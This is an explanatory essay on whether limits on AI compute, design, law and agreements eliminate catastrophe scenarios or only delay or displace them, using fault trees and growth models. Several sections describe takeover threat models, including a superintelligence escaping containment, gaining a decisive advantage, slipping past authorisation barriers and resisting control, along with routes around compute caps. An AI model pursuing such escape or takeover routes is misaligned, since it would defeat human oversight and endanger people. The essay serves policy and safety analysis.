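# Whether limits on AI design, training and resources eliminate projected threats or only shift them

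## What it means to eliminate a threat or to shift it

Many of the catastrophes that people fear from artificial intelligence depend on conditions that somebody could in principle withhold. Developers need enormous numbers of specialised chips to build the most capable systems, and a system that acts on its own needs access to the internet, machines or somebody's bank account. Proposals for preventing catastrophe often limit one of these conditions. A *threat scenario* is a described sequence of events by which AI causes large-scale harm. A *constraint* is anything that limits what an AI system, its builders or its users can do, whether it comes from nature, design, law or agreement. Some writers think that a constraint can make a threat scenario impossible, while others think that the threat returns later or by other means.

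Limits on computing power illustrate the disagreement. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre urges governments to stop short of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work. The essay gives Aguirre's own opinions, not an official position of the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit organisation that publishes it. In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, he argues that two limits together can likely prevent a runaway to superintelligence: a hard cap on the computation that goes into an AI system, and a ceiling on how fast the finished system runs. He considers these limits practical because chips, unlike software, cannot be copied at almost no cost and sent across a border in seconds. Chips are scarce, expensive and very hard to make, so checking compliance would involve only a handful of large companies.

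Critics reply that researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing, so a forbidden system will in time fit under the cap. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of this gain that run from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If a dangerous system needs a thousand times the permitted amount today, it would fit under the cap in a little over six years at the low estimate and in less than two at the high one. Governments can lower the cap in response, but eventually the computing would fit on clusters too small to monitor. If one consumer graphics chip were enough, governing AI through computing power would probably become infeasible.

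Aguirre accepts much of this. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and he accepts that if the most capable systems followed the same trend, a cap would not be useful for very long. He still claims it would provide "valuable time and crucial control". The two sides therefore disagree less about the trend than they seem to, and much of their dispute is over whether delaying a threat by some years counts as preventing it.

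Whether a cap on computing eliminates a threat or only shifts it is also partly a question of fact, because it depends on how much computing researchers need to discover better methods. If they need huge amounts, a cap slows those discoveries too. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, treats this as a key crux in the related debate about self-improving AI. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) counts how many innovations in a catalogue of past ones used less computing than a given cap, and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically.

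### Basic terms

*Compute* is short for computing power. Its unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as one multiplication. The amount of compute a task uses is given as a total number of FLOP, and the speed of hardware as FLOP per second.

Developers use compute at two stages. In *training*, they feed data to a model and repeatedly adjust the numbers inside it (its parameters, or weights) until it performs well. *Inference* is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. A cap on training alone does not limit everything that makes a system capable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science from letting models use more compute at inference to generate intermediate steps before the final answer.

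An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters the developer has published. Anyone with the hardware can run and change it, and the developer cannot withdraw it. An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by choosing and carrying out actions, such as creating files or using websites, with little or no human oversight. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is hypothetical AI that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence would be far more capable than AGI. The "runaway" that worries Aguirre is an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid rise in capability driven by AI systems that improve their successors.

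### What holds a constraint up

Constraints differ in what would have to change for them to stop working.

Some limits rest on physical law. All the energy people use ends up as waste heat, which the Earth can shed only by radiating it into space. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) uses this to derive a ceiling on energy use that no gain in efficiency can raise. Energy use reaches the ceiling when the added heat brings the planet's surface to 100 °C. Nobody can repeal this limit, but it would not protect people, because they would die well before the surface got that hot.

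Limits that rely on scarcity are less permanent. According to Aguirre, only one company, ASML, makes the machines that etch AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of those chips. A cap on compute is enforceable largely because of this bottleneck, which competitors or cheaper hardware could remove.

Developers can also impose a constraint by design. One safeguard that Bengio and colleagues define is *sandboxing*, in which a developer restricts a system's ability to affect the outside world, for example by cutting off its internet access. The restriction lasts as long as the developer wants it and the barrier works.

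The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is an example of a legal constraint. It prohibits some uses of AI and regulates others according to risk, but it exempts military AI. It came into force about three and a half years after it was proposed. Where no common authority can pass a law, constraints have to come from agreement. Aguirre proposes that the United States and China each decide against building superintelligence, and then make an agreement, with verification, so that each can be sure the other is keeping to it.

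Real proposals usually rely on several of these supports at once. Under Aguirre's plan, a law sets the cap, chips are scarce enough that only a few companies need watching, and built-in security features report what the chips are doing. The plan also uses a physical limit to check where chips are. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that returns a signed message quickly enough must be close to the station that sent the query. A new government could change the rule about what to do with a chip in the wrong place, but not the physical limit that the check relies on.

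### Five things that can happen

Suppose a school blocks chatbots on its network because pupils have been handing in essays they did not write.

| Outcome | Meaning | At the school |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | The constraint makes the threat impossible or negligible, and no comparable threat takes its place | Pupils write their own essays, and no other kind of cheating grows |
| Displacement | The constraint lowers one threat and raises another, by moving it to another actor, place, method or stage | Pupils stop using chatbots and pay a student to write for them |
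| Delay | The constraint postpones the threat without making it less likely in the end | Few pupils own a phone this year; next year nearly all do, and the chatbot essays return |
| Circumvention | People reach the blocked result by a route that the constraint does not cover, while it stays in force | A pupil downloads an open-weight model at home and brings it in on a laptop |
| Relaxation | Those who maintain the constraint loosen or remove it | Teachers want chatbots for planning lessons, and the school lifts the block |

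Elimination, displacement and delay describe what happens to the threat, while circumvention and relaxation describe how the constraint gives way. Several of these terms can therefore apply to the same case. If pupils take a year to find a way round the block, they have circumvented it, but it has also delayed them by a year. Aguirre's main claim is elimination, and his fallback is delay.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three ways to circumvent a limit on training compute. A developer can use more compute at inference instead of in training. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one, yields comparable capability for much less compute. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute of the original training. Governments can also relax their rules.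 A 2023 United States executive order required AI developers to report on their use of compute, but the government has since rescinded it.

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, expects rules mainly to displace harm. He argues that companies respond to a rule by splitting a product into parts that each stay under the threshold, moving a function to another country, or passing the risk on to their customers. Harm then decreases where the regulator is looking and increases where monitoring is weaker, sometimes becoming more intense. Paz bases this argument on the general theory of complex systems, which gives regulators a reason to look for displaced harm but no estimate of how much they will find.

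### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, offers a way to sort the larger claims. It starts from a two-premise argument for catastrophe: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Extremely powerful" means capable of threatening human survival. "Destroy" covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so deep that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It does not cover AI systems merely holding political power. If humanity survives, one of the premises must fail, and the paper describes four ways that could happen.

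**Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. Nobody has to maintain this constraint, which puts it closest to physical law, although a problem that is merely too hard for today's scientists may not stay that way. Cappelen and colleagues name Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current methods, as a defender of the view that larger language models will not lead to AGI, because the ability to plan cannot come from scale. They raise three objections to the story:

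- AI systems at roughly human level could improve AI, and each improvement would speed up the next.
- Superintelligence may not be necessary, since millions of human-level systems in charge of weapons and large parts of the economy could be dangerous enough.
- Performance has so far risen predictably with compute, which suggests that AGI is on the way.

They add that doubts about scaling may be more relevant to the next few decades than to the next few thousand years, the period they are considering.

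*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) shows that, under stated assumptions about power and heat, capability cannot become infinite in a finite time. In simplified form, if *I* is capability and its rate of growth never exceeds *c*(1 + *I*) for some constant *c*, then *I* stays finite at every date. This still allows exponential growth, which could be very fast if *c* is large. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points to a more ordinary limit, the time and energy it takes to build things, however capable the builder. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) accepts that improvement in methods must level off somewhere but puts the ceiling very far away, since language models seem to learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) likewise puts the minimum energy needed for computation far below what current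 hardware uses.

**Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful. This story relies on law and agreement, and the scarcity of chips helps with enforcement. Aguirre's cap is an example. A ban on anything stronger than present systems would have an unclear boundary. Banning all machine learning would draw a clearer line but sacrifice far more, and the most radical version would outlaw programming languages. Cappelen and colleagues object that the world does not agree that AI is an existential threat, and that governments and companies have strong reasons to keep building it. Even a shared belief in the danger might not be enough, because each party in a race gains from its own progress while everyone bears the risk.

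They think an accident could break the deadlock, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. Yet air pollution kills about seven million people a year, and there is no general ban on the devices that cause it. Some accidents did change policy, but none has shaped a technology for a thousand years.

In the alignment scenario, extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals give them no reason to destroy humanity. This depends on how they are designed, though a system with no interest in human affairs would be enough. The paper expresses doubt that developers will achieve even that.

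- Companies want AI workers that advance one firm's interests against another's, and training for that purpose builds in conflict with some people.
- Almost any goal takes scarce resources, and a system may resist human control even if it has nothing against humans.
- If an indifferent system flew off into space, its makers would go back to work on one that they could use.
- The best-known technique for alignment adjusts a model toward the outputs that human raters prefer, which in the authors' view does not look like a path to safety in the long run.

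**Oversight.** In this scenario, powerful systems with dangerous goals exist, but people reliably detect them and switch them off. This too relies on design, and on institutions that keep using the safeguards that designers supply. The required reliability is hard to achieve because most safeguards depend on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch, and small risks add up. For illustration, if oversight had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one failure in a thousand years would be about 63 per cent. AI might help improve the safeguards, but Cappelen and colleagues expect periods when new capabilities outpace them. They also doubt that developers would stop at a safe system, since its safety would encourage them to build a stronger one.

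All four stories are claims that a threat would be eliminated for several thousand years. By that standard, a ban that held for twenty years and then lapsed would be a failure, though not for someone who wanted those twenty years to work on alignment.

Cappelen and colleagues treat the stories as layers of protection, any one of which is enough to prevent destruction. They estimate the risk of destruction by multiplying the probabilities that each of the four layers fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If every layer has a 10 per cent chance of success, the risk is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. At 50 per cent it is 6.25 per cent, and at 90 per cent it is 0.01 per cent. The inputs are guesses, and the highest of these results is 6,561 times the lowest, so the calculation is most useful for showing what an optimist has to believe. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80 per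 cent chance of success must still give alignment and oversight together at least 75 per cent to keep the risk no higher than 5 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues consider a risk of at least 5 per cent hard to avoid.

One layer of protection can also undermine another. In a scenario from Cappelen and colleagues, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because no disaster occurs, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system bypasses the old safeguard and destroys humanity. Oversight worked, but it prevented the accident that might have led to a ban. In the terms of the school example, this is displacement to a later stage of development and a far larger scale. Cappelen and colleagues do not conclude that anyone should allow the smaller disaster. Preventing an accident averts the harm it would have done and may hardly change the chance of a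 ban. They suggest that safety researchers also prepare to use the accidents and near-accidents that do happen as grounds for a ban.

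## When blocking one step removes a threat

A fire needs fuel, air and a source of ignition, so removing any one of them prevents it. But the ignition could come from a cigarette, a candle or a faulty wire, so a building where nobody smokes can still burn down. Engineers draw these relationships as a *fault tree*, a diagram with the unwanted outcome at the top and the events and conditions that could combine to cause it below. They have used fault trees to study the safety of nuclear power plants. The same method can show whether a constraint on AI eliminates a threat scenario or leaves other ways for it to happen.

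Logic gates connect the layers of the tree. An event above an AND gate can happen only if every event directly below the gate happens, while an event above an OR gate needs only one of them. Fuel, air and ignition sit under an AND gate, and the cigarette, the candle and the wire sit under an OR gate below "ignition".

A *minimal cut set* is a combination of conditions that is sufficient for the outcome but would not be if any one of them were removed. The fire has three, each consisting of fuel, air and one source of ignition. A constraint eliminates the fire only if it breaks all three. Removing the fuel does so, because fuel belongs to every set, but banning cigarettes breaks only one. Similarly, blocking one condition eliminates an AI threat only if that condition belongs to every combination sufficient for the harm. This test can give the wrong answer if the tree is incomplete, for example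 if it omits lightning as a source of ignition.

The gates also affect how likely the outcome is. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the effective altruism website EA Forum, distinguishes two ways of modelling a disaster. In a conjunctive model, several conditions must hold together, so the disaster can be no more likely than the least likely condition. In a disjunctive model, any one condition is enough, so the disaster is at least as likely as the most likely condition. The entry's conjunctive example is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, and its disjunctive example is an essay by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. Real disasters can combine both structures. If a disaster follows from C1 and C2 together, or from C3 alone, then blocking C1 makes C2 harmless but leaves C3 able to cause the disaster.

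### A fault tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for the best-known story about AI. In that story, people build a "seed" AI that can improve its own software or hardware. It produces increasingly intelligent successors, a process called *takeoff*, until one is superintelligent. The superintelligence gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate the world completely, and uses it to cause a global catastrophe such as human extinction.

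Six conditions must all hold for this to happen:

- Takeoff to superintelligence is possible.
- Somebody creates a seed AI.
- Containment fails, so the superintelligence gains its decisive advantage.
- Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on its unsafe goals.

The six steps sit under an AND gate, so blocking any one of them would eliminate this scenario. Some are much harder to block than others because they have OR gates beneath them. A seed AI could be a system of roughly human intelligence, or one that is worse than people at most things but good at coding and AI research. It could also imitate the human brain, in part or in full. Full imitation requires scanning a brain, translating the scan into a digital model and running the model. A ban on detailed brain scanning would therefore prevent full imitation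 but not the other kinds of seed AI.

Takeoff could also happen in several ways. An AI could obtain more hardware, develop faster hardware or write better software, and Barrett and Baum allow for a fast and a slow version of each. A cap on compute like Aguirre's most directly limits the amount of hardware and does less against a takeoff from better software.

A constraint can also make one condition less likely and another more likely. Barrett and Baum note that if developers create a seed AI early, when hardware and programming tools are less advanced, its takeoff could be slower and easier to contain. But researchers would have had less time to learn how to make its goals safe. A constraint that delays the seed AI would therefore make safe goals more likely and containment less likely. Its overall effect depends on which change is larger, and the tree includes no probabilities that could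 settle this. Barrett and Baum left them out because many are highly uncertain.

Barrett and Baum did not know which gate to draw for some parts of the tree. One such part covers four kinds of measure that developers could build into a seed AI before takeoff: safe goals, goals that stay stable as the system changes, openness to correction during takeoff, and anything else that might help. Any one of these might be enough, or a safe system might need all four, since safe goals are useless if they do not last. Barrett and Baum therefore label the gate "AND/OR?". As an illustration, if each measure had an even chance of working, independently of the others, the chance of failure would be about 6 per cent if one were enough and about 94 per cent if all four were necessary.

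Barrett and Baum describe another important gate inconsistently. They write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail *or* if people fail to contain the resulting superintelligence, which would mean that both safeguards have to work. They then restate this as the AI taking off *and* escaping containment, which would mean that either safeguard is enough. The second version better fits their definition of containment as any measure that keeps an AI from gaining a decisive advantage. Anyone using the tree to choose a constraint would first have to settle which version is right.

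The six conditions are necessary for one particular scenario. Sotala (2019), in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, points out that an AI could cause a catastrophe with only a *major* strategic advantage, enough to threaten human society without dominating the world. Blocking a decisive advantage would not prevent that. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes an "accumulative" path with no takeover, in which smaller, connected disruptions add up until they cross critical thresholds. Containing every superintelligence would still leave these disruptions to deal with.

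### A chain that is sufficient but not necessary

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, analyzes a faster version of the takeover story by separating three things that people often conflate when discussing superintelligence. *Intelligence* is how well a system picks out ideas that turn out to be right, compared with another system that has the same knowledge and computing budget. *Knowledge* is the relevant information a system can reach without running new experiments or breaking into anything. *Control* is the set of actions it can carry out with its permissions, tools and physical access.

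Luuk then states six conditions for a fast catastrophe, where "fast" means minutes to a couple of weeks and "slow" means months to years.

| Condition | What a fast catastrophe requires | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | A superintelligent agent exists | No such agent exists |
| T2 | (a) It already has the knowledge it needs | (b) It lacks some of that knowledge |
| T3 | (a) If it lacks knowledge, it gets it fast | (b) It gets it slowly |
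| T4 | (a) It turns knowledge into enough control for a catastrophe fast | (b) It does so slowly |
| T5 | With enough knowledge and control, it is able to cause a catastrophe | None given |
| T6 | (a) It misuses this ability fast | (b) It misuses it eventually, or (c) never |

His Proposition 1 combines them, with ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", and Z* for the outcome in which the agent gains catastrophic supremacy:

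T1 ∧ (T2a ∨ (T2b ∧ T3a)) ∧ T4a ∧ T5 ∧ T6a ⇒ Z*

The only choice in Proposition 1 is the one in brackets, where the agent either knows enough from the start or learns the rest fast. The proposition therefore has two minimal cut sets, one for each case. Fast learning (T3a) belongs to only one of them, so preventing it does not help if the agent already knows enough. Fast conversion of knowledge into control (T4a) belongs to both, so preventing it blocks both cases. This is a good reason to restrict what AI systems can do, which is Luuk's main recommendation and which he also supports with a simulation.

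Luuk describes three routes through the chain. In "disaster waiting to happen", something capable of causing a catastrophe already exists, and the agent only has to get past a narrow authorisation barrier to use it. In "digital-first escalation", everything the agent needs to learn and do is digital, so it can try things out at computer speed. In "physical-domain innovation", the agent has to invent something new in the physical world. Luuk argues that this third route would be slow however intelligent the agent is, because the experiments take time. Slow experiments give much less protection against the other two routes.

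Luuk claims in Proposition 1 that the conditions are sufficient for a catastrophe, but not that they are necessary. Blocking a step in his chain therefore defeats this particular argument for a fast catastrophe, but doesn't rule out a catastrophe. Luuk acknowledges this in an appendix. An experiment might accidentally start a runaway process, or the catastrophe might take longer than a couple of weeks.

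In Luuk's own account of how systems affect the world, intelligence, knowledge and control can work together. But a system with good instructions and enough control can also do harm without much intelligence, and so can a system with control alone. Luuk compares this to leaders of ordinary ability who inherited an autocratic state and did enormous damage with it. If governments prevented superintelligence, they would break the chain and remove T1, but a mediocre system with control over critical infrastructure would be as dangerous as before. Luuk uses this as an argument against relying on limits to intelligence. He adds Bostrom's point that radically limiting one system leaves another free to start the intelligence explosion, which shifts the threat to a different developer.

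Many of Luuk's preferred constraints replace an "a" in the table with a "b", and a slow route to control can still end in catastrophe if the agent eventually misuses that control. By themselves, these constraints delay the threat. They become more valuable if people notice what is happening in the extra months and shut the route completely. Luuk concedes that this will not work if an agent gets past the barriers before anyone can respond and then acts immediately. He gives machine-speed financial transfers as an example. He also expects commercial pressure to weaken approval steps because they cause delays.

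One objection is that any sufficiently complex system contains some flaw that leads to critical authority, and that a superintelligence would find it. Luuk accepts that if this were true, alignment would be the only protection left. But he denies that superintelligence guarantees a fast way through. The agent would have to find the flaw, get the information and access needed to exploit it, and act before anybody intervened. Whether it could do so depends on the particular system, which people can investigate and change. This rebuts the claim that control must always fail, but it does not establish that any existing system is safe.

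### What a limit can refute

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, thinks that existing limits are enough to rule out the catastrophe scenarios. The subtitle of his article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, describes AGI as an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". His institute, the Internet Governance Project, summarized the argument in *Did AGI write this paper* (2024), a post about the white paper that preceded the article. According to the post, people who predict doom make three connected mistakes: they believe that a machine could have humanlike general intelligence, they ascribe human goals and a desire for self-preservation to it, and they assume that superior computing ability would give it unlimited control over physical resources and social institutions.

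The point about control is a serious problem for Barrett and Baum's scenario. An AI that can calculate anything still needs energy, materials and machines, which calculation alone cannot produce. If no AI could ever dominate the world, the condition that it gains a decisive advantage would be false, and the whole scenario would be eliminated because an AND gate requires every condition to be true.

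A limit rules out only the scenarios that need more than it allows. Suppose economic limits kept any AI from ever controlling more than a tenth of the world's factories. This would rule out a scenario in which an AI needs half of them to build an army of robots, but not one in which it sends a forged order to a single missile base. Showing that *unlimited* control is impossible refutes very little, because hardly any scenario requires it. Sotala's major advantage falls short of world domination. In Luuk's "disaster waiting to happen", the agent only has to reach something that people have already built, and Kasirzadeh's accumulating disruptions do not need one all-powerful system.

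How much a limit refutes also depends on how bad the predicted outcome is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from a permanent loss of human influence over the future. People live in many places and under different conditions, so an argument that AI would cause extinction has to explain why nobody would survive and adapt. A physical limit might defeat that argument but leave the other two outcomes possible.

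Mueller's objection to human-like motives has a similar scope. It counts against scenarios in which a machine rebels because it is ambitious or afraid to die, but not those in which a person uses a machine to attack others. It also doesn't address an example that Barrett and Baum take from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which a system whose only goal is to play chess well hoards the world's resources to play better, without having any human feelings. Separate evidence is needed to show whether real systems would behave like this.

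Some of the limits that Mueller relies on are also easier to lift than physical ones. Institutions keep control away from an AI system only while the people who run them want to, and a company can give a system access to its bank account at any time. Luuk agrees with Mueller that intelligence achieves next to nothing without control. He concludes that governments should restrict AI systems' control, whereas the Internet Governance Project worries that fear of an omnipotent AGI takes resources and attention away from the immediate risks of specific applications. The two positions may overlap, since a rule about what an AI system may do in a power station both addresses a specific application and restricts control.

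### When people switch to another route

Sotala (2016) argues in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that several pathways could each be sufficient for disaster, so people have to deal with all of them. That is correct if the aim is to eliminate the risk. Sienicki and Sienicki claim only that blocking an essential step can reduce the risk from that pathway, and that one has to look at the alternatives before drawing conclusions about the total risk.

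An invented example shows how much the alternatives can matter. Suppose a malicious group needs a capable AI model to cause a disaster and has a 0.5 chance of getting one. With the model, its attack on the power grid would have a 0.2 chance of success, and its attacks on the banks and the water supply would each have a 0.1 chance. The outcomes are independent, and the attacks would be about equally harmful. If the group has the model, the chance that all three attacks fail is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.648, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.352. Multiplying by the 0.5 chance of getting the model gives a total risk of 0.176.

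| Situation | Calculation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.5 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9) | 0.176 |
| Grid protected, group does not adapt | 0.5 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) | 0.095 |
| Grid protected, other chances rise to 0.15 each | 0.5 × (1 − 0.85 × 0.85) | 0.139 |
| Grid protected, other chances rise to about 0.195 each | 0.5 × (1 − 0.805 × 0.805) | 0.176 |
| Chance of getting the model halved | 0.25 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9) | 0.088 |

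Complete protection for the grid reduces the total risk by 46 per cent if the group does not redirect its effort elsewhere. If the group redirects that effort to the banks and the water supply, raising the chance for each to 0.15, more than half of the reduction is lost. At about 0.195 each, the total risk is the same as it was without the protection. Above that, protecting the grid increases the total risk.

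Halving the chance that the group gets the model reduces the risk slightly more than fully protecting the grid. The group would also find it much harder to undo this reduction by switching targets, because every attack needs the model. Even if it raised its chances with the banks and the water supply to 0.15 and kept its 0.2 chance with the grid, the total risk would be about 0.106. To bring the total risk back to 0.176, the group would have to double its combined chance of success from 0.352 to 0.704.

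A shared condition is not always the best place to intervene. Many other people may need the same model for harmless work, so restricting it could be far more disruptive than protecting a grid. The group might also find a substitute for the model, which would mean the attacks did not all depend on it. If one weakness, such as poor passwords, exposes all three targets, the chances are not independent and a single repair could reduce them all.

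### Pressures of finite strength

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at the AI Impacts project, warns against concluding that blocking one route achieves nothing if it sends people to another. Grace suspects that people who worry about AI have a bias in which "any force that isn't zero is taken to be arbitrarily intense". With this bias, they would treat a regulation as worthless if it did not stop every dangerous project, and count a pause as no time at all if it could not last forever. Grace calls this a weak guess and says it may well be unfair to them.

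In the example of the three attacks, the group presumably put so much effort into the grid because it was the easiest target. Attacking the banks or the water supply may need different skills, cost more or carry a greater risk of being caught, and these differences determine how far the chances of those attacks rise. Somebody with this bias would instead assume that the chances must rise to at least 0.195.

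Suppose that 100 groups want to cause a disaster, and that the most each would pay is spread evenly between nothing and 10 million dollars. If the cheapest method costs 2 million, about 80 of them would pay for it. If a constraint blocks that method and the next cheapest costs 6 million, about 40 groups would still go ahead, so the constraint stops about half of the 80. If the next cheapest costs only 2.5 million, about 75 would go ahead, and the constraint stops only about 5.

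Halving the number of attempts can cut the risk by less than half. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, independently of the rest, cutting attempts from 80 to 40 lowers the chance of at least one success only from 98 per cent to 87 per cent. If each attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance, the fall is from 33 per cent to 18 per cent. Extra costs therefore help most against threats that need many attempts by people with limited money, and least against a rich and determined government that needs to succeed only once.

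Grace supports her view with examples of technologies that people pursued slowly or hardly at all, even though they seemed valuable. According to her, the United States banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or genetic modification, even though these might bring a competitive advantage and no explicit agreement rules them out. Someone in China who used gene editing on babies went to prison.

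Useful technologies can also be slow to arrive even when nobody is trying to stop them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928. Bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year in 1930, but nobody made a serious effort to turn his discovery into a drug until 1939.

These cases are good evidence that people do not always develop a technology quickly, even when they have strong incentives to, but weaker evidence that a constraint on AI would last. Grace chose examples of technologies that people had slowed down, and she describes her list as guesses about their economic value. Penicillin eventually arrived, so it is an example of delay. Human cloning comes closer to elimination, but few companies expect to make as much money from it as they do from AI.

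The cost of switching can also fall. If the 6-million-dollar method becomes as cheap as the blocked one within five years, the constraint has delayed the extra attempts by at most five years. An AI system that can search through many plans in seconds may be able to switch with almost no effort, which is why AI safety researchers worry about the "nearest unblocked strategy". Evaluating a constraint requires measuring how much of the harm moves elsewhere and how soon.

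## Experiments and computing power as brakes on self-improvement

Some constraints on AI persist without anyone maintaining them. Training a new model takes time, testing an idea for a better one takes computing power, and cells in a laboratory dish grow at the same rate however capable the AI studying them is. If these bottlenecks are tight enough, an intelligence explosion cannot happen, whatever governments do. If they only slow it down, how fast it still happens matters a great deal.

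### Growth towards infinity

Many models of self-improvement use one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

In the equation dA/dt = *kA^r*, *A* is the capability of an AI system, dA/dt is how fast it grows, and *k* is a positive constant. The exponent *r* sets how strongly existing capability speeds up further growth. If *r* is 1, doubling capability doubles its rate of growth, so growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If *r* is above 1, capability becomes infinite at a finite date.

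Suppose capability starts at 1, *k* is 1, *r* is 2 and time is measured in years. The solution is A = 1/(1 − t), so capability reaches 2 after six months, 10 after about eleven months and infinity after a year. In general, the time to reach infinity is A₀^(1−r)/(k(r−1)), where A₀ is the starting capability. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* uses the same expression as an upper bound on that time for any growth at least this fast. If *r* were 1.1 in this example, capability would take ten years to reach infinity.

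In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) is not sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. Some limit would stop the growth first. But growth heading towards a vertical asymptote could cover an enormous range of capability in very little time before it reached that limit.

Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without an asymptote. If capability A follows dA/dt = A log A, it grows as an exponential of an exponential but stays finite at every date. Such cases are rare among equations of this kind, but they become the norm once a model includes the time each round of improvement takes.

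### The time a generation takes

The equation above treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain fed back at once. But people or AI systems have to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*. If it can never fall below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however large the gains are.

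An asymptote therefore requires generation times to approach zero fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period. Capability must also rise without limit over those generations, but each gain does not have to be bigger than the last.

Suppose each generation doubles capability and takes half as long as the one before, starting at 3 months. The total time is 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 months, so infinitely many generations fit into half a year. Now suppose no generation can take less than half a month.

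| Time elapsed | Every generation takes 3 months | Times halve, with a floor of half a month | Times halve without a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4.5 months | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 months | 4 | 16 | Infinite |
| 12 months | 16 | 65,536 | – |

With a floor on generation time, capability no longer reaches infinity in a finite time, but it still doubles every half month once the floor is reached. A year after the start, it is about 4,000 times as high as it would have been with a steady generation time of 3 months.

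Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and designing a better way to train a large model takes months. An AI system can rewrite its own *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. But the scaffold is a small part of what makes a system good at research, so Ord expects this quick loop to run out of improvements if nothing else changes. The trajectory he considers most plausible starts with exponential growth at human speed. Growth then accelerates as automation shortens the generations, settles into a much faster exponential once they can't get any shorter, and later levels off.

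Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar limit from a different model. He defines a reproduction number R, like the one in epidemiology, as the gain in research productivity that an improvement in AI passes on to later development, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When R is above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. However much research a company does, the rate of this growth cannot exceed ln(R)/τ, where τ is the delay before an improvement makes research more productive. If R is 2 and the delay is six months, the effect of an improvement can double every six months at best. With a one-month delay, it could double every month.

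In the simplest version of Burtsev's model, more researchers or chips speed up progress but don't affect whether it amplifies itself. Sharing improvements between companies can. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.6, and each also gains 0.5 from the other's work. Neither amplifies its own improvements, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. A rule that kept every company below the threshold could fail because companies read each other's papers and hire each other's staff.

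A minimum generation time rules out infinite capability through self-improvement, but few threat scenarios depend on infinite capability. Ord points out that if automation only made AI research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the progress curve, a decade of progress would happen every year. Safety researchers and public institutions would have a tenth of the time to respond. He suggests that governments could require leading developers to report their generation times, which would at least show whether those times were still limiting the pace of self-improvement.

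### When research runs short of compute

AI research needs experiments to find out which ideas work. Better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, but they do not supply more chips for experiments. Many people therefore expect a *software-only* intelligence explosion, one driven by better algorithms while the stock of chips stays fixed, to stall for lack of compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examine this argument with a production function, an economic formula that relates inputs to output. The inputs here are research compute *K* and research labour *L*, which can be human or artificial. The result depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If it is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a company short of compute can compensate with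 more research labour. The inputs are complements if it is below 1, and the scarcer one then limits output.

With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, research output is

F = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

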